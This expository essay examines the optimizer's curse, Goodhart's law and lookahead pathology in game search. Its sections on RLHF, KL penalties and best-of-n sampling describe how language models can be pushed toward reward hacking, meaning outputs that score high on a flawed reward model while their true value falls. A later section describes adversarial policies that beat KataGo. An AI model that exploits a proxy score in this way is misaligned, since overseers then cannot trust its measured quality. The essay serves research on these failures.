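Including speculative options can lead to a worse choice even when those options are, on average, no worse than the others. In *The best cause will disappoint you* (2026), the blogger titotal simulated a choice among thirty charitable projects whose true effects all came from the same distribution, with a standard deviation of 100 lives. The errors in the estimates had a standard deviation of 50 lives for half the projects and 200 for the rest. The project with the highest estimate came from the less certain group 93% of the time. Ignoring that group saved nearly twice as many lives on average, because estimates for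 the better-studied projects were a much better guide to their true effects.

Errors that the options share do less damage. If all three classes at the school sit an easy test, their results rise together and the ranking stays the same. When options are equally good, a correlation of ρ between their errors multiplies the average disappointment by √(1 − ρ), so a correlation of 0.75 halves it. If the firm's five speculative projects all depended on one forecast and had identical errors, the firm would pick one of them 37% of the time instead of 90%. A shared error still matters if one option is to do nothing, since an easy test makes every reading programme look better than none. Errors do more damage when the options' true values are similar, because luck then decides more of the ranking.

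### Shrinking the estimates

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to adjust every estimate before choosing, using what is already known about options of that kind. Suppose their true values have a mean of M and a standard deviation of τ, and the estimate V has an error with a standard deviation of σ. The adjustment moves the estimate toward the mean and keeps only a fraction α of its distance from it:

corrected estimate = M + α(V − M)

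A small α removes most of the error, but it also removes most of the real difference between this option and the average one. The average squared error that remains is (1 − α)²τ² + α²σ². Setting the derivative with respect to α to zero gives the best fraction:

α = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

If true values and errors are both normally distributed, the corrected estimate equals the expected true value given by Bayes' rule. The fraction α measures how reliable the original estimate is. It is close to 1 when errors are small compared with the real differences between options, and close to 0 when errors are large compared with those differences.

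In the example with thirty or a thousand options, τ and σ are both 1, so α is one half. The top estimates of 2.9 and 4.6 become 1.4 and 2.3, which is what the options are really worth. The same option comes first, because every estimate shrinks by the same proportion.

The correction changes the firm's choice. Suppose the firm knows from past projects that the mean is −5 and the standard deviation is 15, which is correct for these ten, but doesn't know which projects are good. Then α is 0.98 for a familiar project and 0.02 for a speculative one. A familiar project with an estimate of 12 gets a corrected estimate of 11.7, while a speculative one with an estimate of 99 drops to −2.7. To come first, a speculative project would need an estimate of about 770, which would take an error nearly eight times its standard deviation, so the firm will practically always choose a familiar project.

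*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* proves that this correction works in general. If the prior and the error sizes are right, an option's corrected estimate is its average true value given all the estimates. The chosen option is therefore worth its corrected estimate on average, and no other way of choosing from the same estimates does better on average. Adding more options doesn't weaken either result. So the fourth premise has a good defence, because choosing the top corrected score gives the best average result even though the top uncorrected score may not mark the best option.

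### When the correction is wrong

The firm's correction requires a prior and the size of the errors, and the firm can get either wrong. If it thinks the speculative estimates have errors of 50 when the real figure is 100, it still does well, choosing a speculative project only about 7% of the time. If it thinks the errors are 20, it chooses one 79% of the time. If it has the right error sizes but uses a vague prior, with a standard deviation of 300 instead of 15, the correction barely changes the estimates and the firm again chooses badly nine times in ten.

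A wide search makes such mistakes more harmful. In the earlier example, the options' true values and errors both had a standard deviation of 1. Suppose that for one option in a hundred, the error's standard deviation is instead 10, but the searcher doesn't know this and halves every estimate. Among thirty options there is usually no such option, and the chosen one is worth about 1.3 on average. Among a thousand there are about ten, and one of them nearly always comes first. The searcher then expects a value of nearly 8 and gets about 0.2 on average, so searching more options has made the result worse. Something similar can happen if every option's error comes from a single distribution in which extreme errors are much more common than in a normal one.

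An analyst can estimate the winner's value without a prior by choosing with one set of data and estimating with another. The school could pick a reading programme on this year's results and test it on new classes before announcing how well it works. Luck in the first trial has no effect on the second, so the new estimate is unbiased. But the school has already made its choice by then, and if it held back some of its data for the second step, it chose with less information. Berman and colleagues found that no method was best for every purpose. A version of data splitting gave the least biased estimates when the options were nearly equal, but leaving the estimates alone worked better when the differences were large.

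### A dispute among charity evaluators

People who compare charities have argued for years about whether anyone can make these corrections in practice. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued for them in *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally* (2011). He asks whether to eat at a new restaurant with three reviews averaging 5 stars or an older one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most people would trust the older one. A beer-rating site's formula, which adds ten imaginary average reviews of 3.66 stars each to every beer's real ones, would give the new restaurant 3.97 stars and the older one 4.70.

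Karnofsky noted that the site gives no reason for adding ten reviews rather than one or a hundred, and that its rankings changed dramatically when it changed the number. The problem is harder for charities because it isn't clear which group to average. A deworming charity could be compared with other deworming charities, with health charities or with everything people do to help others. One reader, David Barry, calculated how much the choice of group can matter. Suppose the top 5% of programmes of some kind save a life for $100. The typical programme then saves a life for about $260 if the middle 95% cover a tenfold range of cost-effectiveness, and for about $4,500 if they cover a ten-thousandfold range.

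The shape of the prior matters too. Karnofsky considers a stranger who demands money and threatens to do enormous harm otherwise. Suppose your prior for the value of an action has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the estimated value of paying is X, with an error that also has a standard deviation of X. The formula for α then gives a corrected value of X/(X² + 1). This is about 0.1 when X is 10 and about 0.001 when X is 1,000, so the more extravagant the threat, the less reason there is to pay. The philosopher Toby Ord replied that a normal distribution is the wrong prior for such cases. The objection is serious because a normal prior assigns almost no probability to extreme values. With a prior that gives them more probability, the correction can be much weaker.

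Karnofsky concluded that a person's intuition often does better than an explicit formula, because it draws on far more experience than anyone can write down. Christian Smith, who had been the point person for GiveWell's main cost-effectiveness analyses, disagreed with calling this a Bayesian correction. In *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019), he argues that such a correction works for an organisation with plenty of records of its past estimates and their results. Most charitable programmes have no such records, and some causes are entirely new. Smith argues that "a state of ignorance is not a probability distribution", so inventing a prior to fill the gap is a "wrong-way reduction", David Chapman's term for a simple-looking solution that turns out to be more problematic than the original problem.

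Christian Smith is right that the data are often missing, and that a formula can make a guess look like a measurement. But leaving the estimates unadjusted is also a guess, because it sets α to 1 for every option, as if all the estimates were perfectly reliable. They are not, since a rough calculation is less reliable than a careful trial. In the firm's case, adjusting the estimates using a guess at the error that was wrong by a factor of two still prevented most of the bad choices.

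As a compromise, GiveWell's staff currently use judgment to adjust individual inputs to a calculation, as *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models* (2023) explains. For example, follow-ups to one study found that deworming children raised their incomes as adults by 10%. GiveWell cuts this effect by 87% because nobody has replicated it and the children gained little extra schooling. The staff also found places where they had taken noisy data at face value. To account for mosquitoes' resistance to insecticide, their model reduced the benefit of bednets by 59% in Chad and 14% in neighbouring Nigeria, a difference they now think is mostly noise.

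Noah Haber, who won a GiveWell prize for criticizing its methods, proposed ranking programmes by a cautious figure, such as one that the true value has an 80% chance of exceeding. GiveWell replied that this would penalize uncertain programmes twice, because its inputs already include a discount. The rule can also be too lenient when nobody has discounted the inputs. For normal errors, the usual way to calculate the 80% figure is to subtract 0.84 standard deviations from each estimate. If the firm did this, it would still choose a speculative project about half the time. GiveWell admits it can't tell whether its own adjustments bring it closer to the truth, because it hardly ever observes the true values.

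### Errors that computing can remove

Muehlhauser defines an option's true value as the estimate you would reach with unlimited time, money and computing power. By that definition, a searcher with all three makes no errors, so the curse doesn't apply. But the searcher in the exhaustive-search argument has only unlimited computing power, so its estimates can still be wrong for lack of the trials and surveys that money would pay for.

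Computing power does remove errors of approximation. A program that estimates a chess position by playing a few thousand random games from it will overrate some moves by chance, but a machine that can search to the end of the game will not. Unlimited computing power would also let a machine apply Bayes' rule exactly, to any number of options and with any pattern of correlated errors, so it would not need the simplified formula above. Under the machine's own prior, the average disappointment would then be zero. The actual disappointment depends on whether that prior is sound, and Leike and Hutter's theorems about AIXI show that perfect calculation doesn't guarantee a sound prior.

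Calculation can't remove errors that come from missing data. If a school has results from only three classes, no calculation will reveal how a fourth would have done. A wider search therefore needs more data as well. Errors usually shrink with the square root of the number of observations, so to keep the disappointment as low with a thousand equally good options as with thirty, a searcher needs to collect about two and a half times as many observations of each option, or about 84 times as many in all.

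No amount of computing power or data about the score can correct a wrong definition either. The town in the earlier example left clean water out of its scoring function, and repeated measurements would not average out that error. Even if the town knew exactly how every budget affected schools and roads, so that σ was 0 and α was 1, the correction would leave its scores unchanged. Goodhart's Curse concerns this kind of error. It is the claim that strongly maximizing a proxy selects for options where the proxy exceeds true value.

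## When harder selection lowers true value

A company that judges programmers by how many lines of code they write will rate a long-winded programmer above a good one. If it starts paying by the line, programmers have a reason to write longer programs, and the count becomes even less informative.

That last step is an example of Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to break down once somebody uses it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the law its best-known wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Yudkowsky combined the law with the optimizer's curse and called the result Goodhart's Curse. An option can score high because it is good or because it is overrated, and a wider search finds more options of both kinds, even if nobody is trying to game the score.

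As with the optimizer's curse, the option that scores highest may be overrated and still be the best one available. It is harder to determine when more searching leads to a worse choice.

### Four mechanisms

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways in which a measure and a goal come apart.

The regressional kind is the random error of the optimizer's curse, and every inexact measure has it. A school that admits the pupils with the top marks in one exam admits some who were just lucky that day, but the admitted pupils as a group are still better than average.

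In the extremal kind, a relationship that holds in ordinary conditions fails at the extremes. A wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than it was built for, so the damage at the top of its scale is worse than one would expect from its ordinary readings.

The causal kind happens when someone acts on the measure, or on something that links it to the goal. For example, a teacher who changes the marks on a test raises the average score without teaching the students anything.

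The adversarial kind needs another agent with different goals. In a possibly untrue story about colonial India, the British authorities paid a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it.

Selecting options by their scores is enough to trigger the regressional and extremal kinds of Goodhart's law. The causal kind also requires an intervention, and the adversarial kind requires someone else who responds. In the exhaustive-search argument, the options are actions, so choosing one is an intervention and the causal kind can occur too. For example, if a machine scores its actions by pupils' marks, its search will include changing the marks. A perfect world model would predict that the pupils learn nothing from this, but that wouldn't lower the action's score, because the score depends only on the marks.

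### Three answers to one question

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) gives an example in which a language model has three possible answers to a question, with true values of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The model gives the first and second answers 49% of the time each, and the third 2% of the time. The score gives 60% weight to true value and 40% to a misleading feature, such as a confident tone, which is strongest in the third answer. The three scores are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64.

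This score would look good in a test on typical answers. It correctly ranks the first answer above the second, and its correlation with true value is 0.88 across everything the model produces.

Gans uses the example to show what can happen when training pushes a model toward high scores. The same thing happens with best-of-n, which draws n answers at random and keeps the one with the highest score:

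1. It returns the second answer only if all n draws are the second answer, which has a probability of 0.49ⁿ.
2. It returns the third answer if that answer comes up at all, which has a probability of 1 − 0.98ⁿ.
3. It returns the first answer the rest of the time, with a probability of 0.98ⁿ − 0.49ⁿ.

Multiplying each probability by the answer's true value and adding up gives

average true value = 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.98ⁿ − 0.3 × 0.49ⁿ

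| Answers drawn (n) | Average score | Average true value | Chance of returning the third answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.552 | 0.743 | 2% |
| 4 | 0.613 | 0.844 | 8% |
| 10 | 0.624 | 0.808 | 18% |
| 19 | 0.626 | 0.741 | 32% |
| 100 | 0.637 | 0.466 | 87% |
| Exhaustive search | 0.640 | 0.400 | 100% |

The first few draws help because they usually replace the second answer with the first. After that, extra draws mostly add chances of finding the third. From n = 19 onward, the result is worse than a single random answer, even though the average score keeps rising. Exhaustive search checks all three answers and always returns the third, which is the worst.

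Making the third answer rarer only delays this. If it came up once in a million draws, best-of-n would stay above its starting average until n reached about 357,000. But exhaustive search scores every option regardless of how common it is, so rarity doesn't help. A small change in the score would remove the problem. If the third answer had scored 0.61 instead of 0.64, more search would raise the average true value toward 0.9.

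### Light and heavy tails

The effect of selecting from a long list of options depends heavily on how often very large errors occur. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows. Financial returns are a standard example, because very large gains and losses are far more common than they would be under a normal distribution, which is light-tailed.

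*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) writes an option's score as U = V + X, where V is its true value and X is the error. The paper examines how the average true value of an option picked at random from those scoring above a threshold *t* changes as *t* rises. Two of its theorems assume that V and X are independent and that V has a finite average.

If true value V has no upper limit and the error X has a thin enough tail, average true value rises without limit as selection gets harder. The tail is thin enough when Pr(X > t + 1) / Pr(X > t) tends to zero as t grows, which is true of normal errors. But if the error is subexponential (a slightly stronger condition than heavy-tailed) and V has a sufficiently lighter tail, average true value returns to what it was before any selection. The exact requirement on V is that, for some p > 1, tᵖ × Pr(V > t) / Pr(X > t) tends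 to zero as t grows.

Suppose true values follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The table gives the average true value of options with a given score, first with normal errors of the same size and then with heavy-tailed errors (a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom).

| Score | Average true value, normal errors | Average true value, heavy-tailed errors |
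|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.4 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.04 |

A score of 100 could come from a large true value plus a large error, or from an ordinary true value plus an enormous error. When errors are normally distributed, the first explanation is far more likely because enormous errors are so improbable. When errors are heavy-tailed, the second is more likely, so the score contains almost no information about true value. Choosing the action with that score then loses the gain that a moderate search would have made, though it is no worse than choosing at random.

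Exponential errors fall on the border between cases where harder selection helps and cases where it harms. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) combine these errors with true values spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the errors average 1, the options that score above any threshold of 1 or more have an average true value of 0.58. They call this a weak Goodhart's law, because further selection is useless. Under a strong Goodhart's law, further selection does harm, and this happens when errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's. As a rough guide for such errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that if a measure has a correlation of 0.99 with the goal, being pickier than the top 14% may be counterproductive. Safely choosing the top 1% would take a correlation of about 0.99995.

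All of this is an approximation for a finite list of options, which has a largest error and so can't strictly be heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues treat a finite list as heavy-tailed if its values get large enough and a heavy-tailed distribution fits them well.

### Penalties for departing from normal behaviour

One safeguard is to penalize a machine for departing from its normal behaviour. Developers often do this when they train a language model on human feedback. The model learns to maximize the score from a reward model minus a penalty proportional to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between its new and old behaviour. KL divergence measures how far the probabilities of its outputs have shifted, and is zero if they haven't changed.

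Kwa and colleagues prove that if V and X are independent and light-tailed, and V has no upper limit, then relaxing the penalty raises the true value of the best policy without limit.

If the original model's rewards are heavy-tailed, however, some policies have an arbitrarily high average reward and a KL divergence as close to zero as you like. Suppose the original model has one chance in 10¹⁸ of producing an output with a reward above a million. A new model produces such outputs once in 100,000 attempts and otherwise behaves like the original. Its average reward is at least about 10 higher, but the KL divergence is only about 0.0003. If rewards were normal with a standard deviation of 1, raising the average by 10 would require a KL divergence of at least 50. Because the new model behaves like the original 99.999% of the time, its average true value is hardly any higher if true value is light-tailed.

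The theorem shows that such policies exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think the danger is greater when developers cap the KL divergence at a fixed level. Setting upper and lower limits on the reward would rule these policies out but can introduce other errors. For example, if a trading program's reward ignores losses beyond a certain size, the program has no incentive to keep a large loss from becoming ruinous.

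When errors do have limits, the penalty gives a guarantee. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) shows that if every error lies within a range of width *M*, a KL divergence of *d* can change the average error by at most *M*√(*d*/2). If score and true value both run from 0 to 1, *M* is at most 2, so a divergence of 0.02 can add at most 0.2 to the average overestimate.

This doesn't help if the scoring error affects something the model already does often. In one of Wahi's examples, a model gives a worthless answer half the time, and that answer gets the highest score. The average true value is 0.31 for a single draw, 0.18 for the higher-scoring of two, and close to 0 for the highest-scoring of many.

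### Errors that depend on true value

Kwa and colleagues also checked whether real reward models have heavy tails. They used two of them to score tens of thousands of texts, and the scores mostly looked light-tailed. Yet other researchers have measured true quality falling as models are optimized harder against reward models. Kwa and colleagues suspect this is because the reward models' errors aren't independent of true value.

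They give an example in which true values are normal, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Options worth between −1 and 1 have normal errors with a standard deviation of 2, and all other options have no error. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of true value. Even so, nearly every option that scores above 10 is an ordinary one with a huge error, because options really worth 10 are so much rarer. As the threshold rises, average true value levels off instead of growing. (Kwa and colleagues say it tends to 0, but it tends to 1, because an option worth 1 needs a smaller error than an option worth 0 to reach the same score.)

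A small change makes the search harmful. If only the options worth between −2 and −1 have errors, the average true value of the chosen option tends to −1, which is worse than picking at random. The firm had the same problem with its speculative projects.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, study a heavy-tailed version in which less valuable options tend to have larger errors. True value can't go below 0 and averages 1 over all options. With one setting of their formula, options that score above 100 have an average true value of about 0.0001. Counterintuitively, errors with a lighter tail make true value fall faster here. El-Mhamdi and Hoang also construct a case in which true value falls without limit as selection gets stricter, although the errors at different levels of true value have the same average and variance and differ only in the thickness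 of their tails.

### When the top score is still the best choice

An imperfect score can be harmless. Wahi points out that if a score is too high by the same amount for every option, it still ranks them correctly, so the option with the top score is the best one, however large the error.

Harder selection also raises expected true value when score and true value are jointly normal and positively correlated. If the correlation is 0.3 and the highest-scoring option is 5 standard deviations above the average score, its true value is on average only 1.5 standard deviations above average, but no other option has a higher expected true value. Majka and El-Mhamdi prove a similar result for normal errors that may depend on true value, provided that true value varies more than the errors do. In their result, the average true value of the options above a score threshold keeps growing in proportion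 to the threshold. The correlation between score and true value among those options falls to zero as the threshold rises, so by Strathern's wording the score is no longer a good measure. Maximizing it still works, however, and Majka and El-Mhamdi call this case benign.

Stuart Armstrong argues in *All I know is Goodhart* that you have no reason to search less if all you know is that your score differs from true value. If each possible error is exactly as likely as its opposite, the errors cancel and maximizing the score is still your best guess. You can expect harm only if you know something about the direction of the error. Armstrong imagines a factory that should make nails, with a machine that maximizes straight pieces of metal. We expect disaster because other straight pieces of metal compete with nails for the same material. If true value were instead twice the number of pieces minus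 the number of nails, the score would be just as inaccurate, but maximizing it would do a great deal of good. The original case alarms us because we also know that nobody has values like that.

### The shape of the curve

In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) show that as best-of-n draws more candidates, true value can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. The pattern depends on whether true value increases or decreases with the score at each end of the score range. For example, if true value increases with the score near the bottom of the range but decreases near the top, it rises and then falls as n grows.

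Khalaf and colleagues state that the curve never turns more than once. This is correct if true value changes direction at most once as the score rises, but not in general. Suppose Gans's model also had a fourth answer, with a true value of 1, a score of 0.7 and a frequency of one in a million. The average would rise to about 0.84, fall to 0.40 by n = 500, and then rise again, passing 0.99 before n reached five million. So the result of exhaustive search, which lies at the end of the curve, can't always be predicted from even a long stretch of it.

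### What harm requires

When Yudkowsky introduced Goodhart's Curse, he admitted that nobody had yet convincingly stated its exact conditions. He offered the hint that pursuing true value can raise a proxy even when pursuing the proxy doesn't raise true value. For example, a machine might maximize smiles as a proxy for happiness. Making people happy would produce more smiles than usual, but filling the world with microscopic smiley faces would produce vastly more, with no happiness at all.

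In a fixed list of options, a worse option outranks a better one exactly when its error is higher by more than the difference in their true values. In Gans's example, the proxy score overrates the third answer by 0.24 and underrates the first by 0.28. Their errors differ by 0.52 and their true values by only 0.50, so the third answer outranks the first. Exhaustive search makes a bad choice whenever some bad option outranks every good one. Checking for this directly requires knowing the true value of every option, which would make the proxy unnecessary.

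Theorems published since Yudkowsky's remark give conditions that don't require such a list. Harder search does worse than a more moderate search if the score's errors are independent of true value and have a sufficiently heavier tail. It can do worse than a random choice, even with light tails, if the largest errors belong to poor options. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that the result can also be arbitrarily bad if the score omits something valuable that the search can trade away. Each of these conditions is sufficient, but none is necessary, since Gans's three answers have small errors and involve no trade of resources. Harder search is safe under other conditions, such as independent errors with thin tails or errors that leave the ranking unchanged. To rely on these, a designer has to know how the score behaves on options that nobody has examined.

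## Deeper search in games, planning and translation

Researchers can set how many moves ahead a game program searches, so they can add one move at a time and check whether its play improves. Around 1980, the computer scientists Dana Nau and Donald Beal separately found that in some games deeper search leads to worse moves. For decades before that, deeper search had seemed obviously better, because chess programs that searched deeper won more games.

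### How errors move up the tree

Most chess programs use a form of Shannon's procedure called minimax search, which assumes that the opponent always makes the reply that is worst for you. Suppose you can play A or B, and your opponent has two replies to each. The positions after A score 7 and 2 for you, and those after B score 5 and 4. The opponent would answer A with the reply that leaves you 2, and B with the one that leaves you 4, so B is the better move. A deeper search works back from its furthest level in the same way, taking the highest score on your turns and the lowest on your opponent's.

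Unless the search reaches the end of the game, it starts from estimated scores, and the errors in those estimates move up the tree. *Error Minimizing Minimax* (Wilson, Parker and Nau, 2009) shows how this works when each position has two moves. Suppose a program labels every position as won or lost and is wrong 10% of the time, independently for each position. If both of your moves lose, the program misjudges your position when it mistakes either of them for a win, and the probability of that is 1 − 0.9² = 19%. If both moves win, it has to be wrong about both, and the probability is only 1%. If one wins and the other loses, the probability is 9%. So looking one move further nearly doubles the error rate in lost positions and reduces it in won positions.

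Beal (1999), in *The Nature of Minimax Search*, includes a calculation from 1980 of the average effect. Let *b* be the number of moves in each position, and *k* the proportion of positions that are lost for the player to move. A position is lost if every move leads to a position that is won for the opponent, so for *k* to be the same at every level,

k = (1 − k)ᵇ

If errors are rare and independent, each extra level of search multiplies the average error rate by *bk*/(1 − *k*). The factor is 1.24 with two moves per position, 1.62 with five and 2.82 with forty. Beal had hoped to show why search helps and called the result disappointing.

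### Pearl's board-splitting game

In *Pathology on Game Trees*, Nau (1980) reported an infinite class of game trees in which searching deeper makes decisions "more and more random". Researchers now call this game-tree pathology or lookahead pathology. The best-known example is a game that Judea Pearl had invented to study the efficiency of search methods. Each square of a board contains a 1 or a 0, chosen at random. One player cuts the board in half vertically and throws one half away, the other does the same horizontally, and they alternate until one square is left. If it contains a 1, the player who moved last wins.

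An obvious way to score an unfinished game is to count the remaining 1s. Nau (1982), in *An Investigation of the Causes of Pathology in Games*, calculated how often this score picks the winning move when the other move loses, so a coin flip would be right half the time. With 15 moves left, a program that looks one move ahead is right 58.8% of the time. Looking further ahead lowers this to 56.3% at five moves, 53.8% at ten and 50.1% at thirteen. At fourteen it rises to 100%, because the count is then exact enough to identify every won position.

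The decline is surprising because the score gets much more accurate toward the end of the game. Looking one move ahead is right 94.7% of the time when three moves are left. A deeper search therefore uses better estimates, but passing them up through more levels removes more accuracy than the better estimates add.

*Pathology on Game Trees Revisited, and an Alternative to Minimaxing* (Nau, 1983) uses a game in which players may divide the board into more than two parts. It also tests a second game with the same moves and scoring but a different starting board. In the second game, each branch of the game tree gets a +1 or a −1 at random, and a final square contains a 1 if the branches leading to it sum to more than zero. Two positions one move from the same parent share nearly all the branches leading to them, so they tend to be about equally strong. The table shows how often the program preferred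 a winning move to a losing one with seven moves left.

| Moves searched ahead | Pearl's game, 2 choices | Pearl's game, 5 choices | Similar neighbours, 5 choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.2% | 59.4% | 96.9% |
| 2 | 76.9% | 56.6% | 99.2% |
| 3 | 77.7% | 55.9% | 99.2% |
| 4 | 79.7% | 55.5% | 99.6% |
| 5 | 81.1% | 53.8% | 99.8% |
| 6 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

More choices per move made deeper search harmful in Pearl's game but not in the game with similar neighbours. Nau also proved that under certain conditions, if there are enough choices, a deep search almost always gives every move the same score, so the program has to pick at random.

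### Why chess largely escapes

Chess has more choices per move than any game in the table, but neighbouring positions resemble each other. If you are a queen ahead, you will probably still be a queen ahead after most of your moves. Beal checked this in the ending of king and pawn against king, where the result of every position is known. With the pawn on the edge of the board, all moves led to the same result in 17,773 positions and to different results in 2,870. If results were scattered at random, Beal would have expected about 5,000 positions of the first kind and 15,000 of the second.

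Beal then added this clustering to the 1980 model. With eight moves per position and no clustering, each level of search multiplies the error rate by 1.86. If the moves in 70% of positions are guaranteed to share a result, which is about what Beal found in the pawn ending, the multiplier falls to 0.57, so errors shrink as the search gets deeper.

Another explanation is that some lines of play end early. If a line ends in checkmate a few moves away, the search has an exact result for it instead of an estimate. Nau reports that Pearl analyzed a class of games in which deeper search helps only if the score's error falls by more than half with each extra level. When Pearl let some lines end early at random, the pathology disappeared.

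It is less clear whether chess avoids the pathology because its scores improve with depth. The chess programmers Nau consulted denied that they do, and scoring formulas of the time were notoriously poor in endgames. Pearl's game also shows that improving scores aren't always enough. Luštrek, in *Pathology in heuristic search*, revives the idea in a different form, using scores on a continuous scale instead of just wins and losses. Early in a balanced game, a small error can make a slightly won position look lost. Many moves later, most positions are clearly won or clearly lost, and an error of the same size rarely makes a won position look lost, or the reverse. In Luštrek's model, this is enough to make deeper search helpful even if neighbouring positions are unrelated, but the pathology returns if the scale has too few values.

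These explanations are compatible, and several probably apply to chess. The case for similar neighbours is the strongest, because Nau's two games differ only in how the board is filled and Beal found the same property in real chess positions. But looking further ahead can still be harmful in chess. In *When is it better not to look ahead?*, Nau, Luštrek and colleagues (2010) found such situations in two chess endgames, a modified version of the board game kalah, and the 8-puzzle, where one slides numbered tiles into order.

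### What search adds in chess and Go

Players and programs are usually compared by Elo rating. A player rated 100 points above an opponent should score about 64%, counting a draw as half a win, and a player rated 200 points above should score about 76%. Stockfish's *Useful data* reports how many points Stockfish, a free chess program far stronger than any human, gains by searching one half-move (a move by one side) deeper. Going from one half-move to two added 170 points, from seven to eight added 191, and from 17 to 18 added 52. Every extra half-move in that range helped. Part of the decline is due to draws, which are so common between strong programs that they narrow the rating gaps.

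Extra thinking time has a similar effect. In a 1,000-game match, Stockfish with eight times the normal thinking time won 561 games, drew 434 and lost five against Stockfish with the normal time, a gain of about 218 Elo points. A 20% time advantage added 29 points for version 17.1 and 31 for the much older version 5, so better scoring of positions has not made search redundant.

These searches are not exhaustive, even within the stated depth. According to Stockfish's developers, a program that examined every move could realistically look only about eight to ten half-moves ahead. Stockfish searches much deeper by discarding over 90% of moves, many of them based on its own imperfect scores. This sometimes makes it miss a short forced checkmate that plain minimax would have found at a lower depth, but it plays far better overall.

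Search can greatly improve play in Go. In *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017) rated DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero at 5,185 with search and 3,055 when its neural network picked moves without looking ahead.

### Monte Carlo tree search

AlphaGo Zero uses Monte Carlo tree search rather than minimax, and builds its tree one position at a time. On each pass, the program follows a path down the tree, scores the new position it reaches, and updates the average score of every position along the path. The most common version, called UCT, favours moves with a high average so far but adds a bonus for moves it has rarely tried. Given unlimited passes, it settles on the best move.

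In *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, Nguyen and Ramanujan (2024, first released in 2022) show that UCT's choices can nevertheless get worse for a long time as the search grows. They invented games that vary in their critical rate, the probability that a move other than the best one turns a won position into a lost one. Their theorem covers games with a critical rate of 1, where every such move loses. In these games, if UCT's bonus for rarely tried moves is large enough, extra search makes its decisions worse even when it scores every position perfectly.

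Averaging causes this. A large enough bonus makes the program explore all moves evenly, so it fills in the tree level by level. In these games a single mistake reverses who is winning, and the players' mistakes soon mix won and lost positions. If each position has two moves, the gap between the share of won positions below a good first move and the share below a bad one halves with each level, so ten levels further down it is about a thousandth as large. As these deep levels come to dominate the averages, the two moves look almost equally good.

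The bonus in the theorem is unrealistically large. For a search of 10,000 positions, the constant controlling it would have to be at least 233,000, while programmers commonly use values around 1. But Nguyen and Ramanujan found the problem at much lower settings in their experiments. They ran UCT on 500 games for each combination of settings, with scores modelled on Stockfish's, and let it examine between 10 and 100,000 positions. With a critical rate of 1, more search led to worse decisions at every setting they tried. At 0.9, this happened mainly when there were many moves to choose from or the bonus was large, and at 0.5 it almost never happened. UCT also showed few signs of the problem in Pearl's game.

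It is unclear how much this matters for real games. When Nguyen and Ramanujan estimated critical rates in chess, 40–50% of the positions had rates above 0.9. But they looked only at whether Stockfish's score was above or below zero, so a slip from slightly ahead to slightly behind counted as turning a win into a loss. They don't report a case where giving a real chess or Go program more search made it play worse.

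### Beating strong Go programs

A Go program can also have a weakness that ordinary opponents never find. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. The new program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although human amateurs can beat the new program. In its most successful attack, it lets KataGo build a large ring of stones around a small group, then surrounds the ring. KataGo doesn't react until it is too late to save the ring.

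Extra search protected KataGo only partly. The attack still won most of its games when KataGo made ten million passes through its search tree for each move. Search could correct the mistake by reaching the capture, but the capture is many moves away, and the same network that underestimates the danger also guides which lines are explored. Its errors about the ring are correlated across positions, so averaging over more positions doesn't remove them.

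In December 2022, KataGo's developers began training it on positions based on these attacks. *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that a newly trained opponent beat the strongest network from December 2023 in 91% of games, with KataGo making 512 search passes per move. The opponent used a different trick, which led KataGo to give away two stones for no apparent reason.

### Planning with an inaccurate model

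A Go program is given the rules of the game, but a robot usually has to learn from experience what its actions lead to, and errors in what it has learned compound over a long plan. Suppose a delivery robot can collect a nearby parcel worth 1, or cross ten corridors to reach a parcel worth 4, and gets nothing if any corridor is blocked. Each corridor is clear 80% of the time, so trying for the distant parcel is worth 4 × 0.8¹⁰ = 0.43 on average. But the robot has tried similar corridors ten times and got through nine times, so it estimates the chance at 90%. It calculates that trying for the distant parcel is worth 4 × 0.9¹⁰ = 1.39, and chooses that over the nearby one.

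A robot that planned only five steps ahead would ignore the distant parcel and take the nearby one, the better choice. But if corridors really were clear 90% of the time, the robot would lose 0.39 by planning only five steps ahead. So the best planning horizon depends on how accurate the model is.

Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues analyzed this trade-off in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (2015). They shortened the horizon with a discount factor, a number below 1 that multiplies a reward once for every step of delay. They proved a limit on how much an agent can lose by planning with an estimated model. The limit combines the loss from neglecting later rewards, which shrinks as the horizon gets longer, with the loss from errors in the model, which grows with the horizon but shrinks as the agent collects more data. In their experiments on small, randomly generated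 problems, agents with little data did best with a fairly short horizon, and the best horizon got longer with more data.

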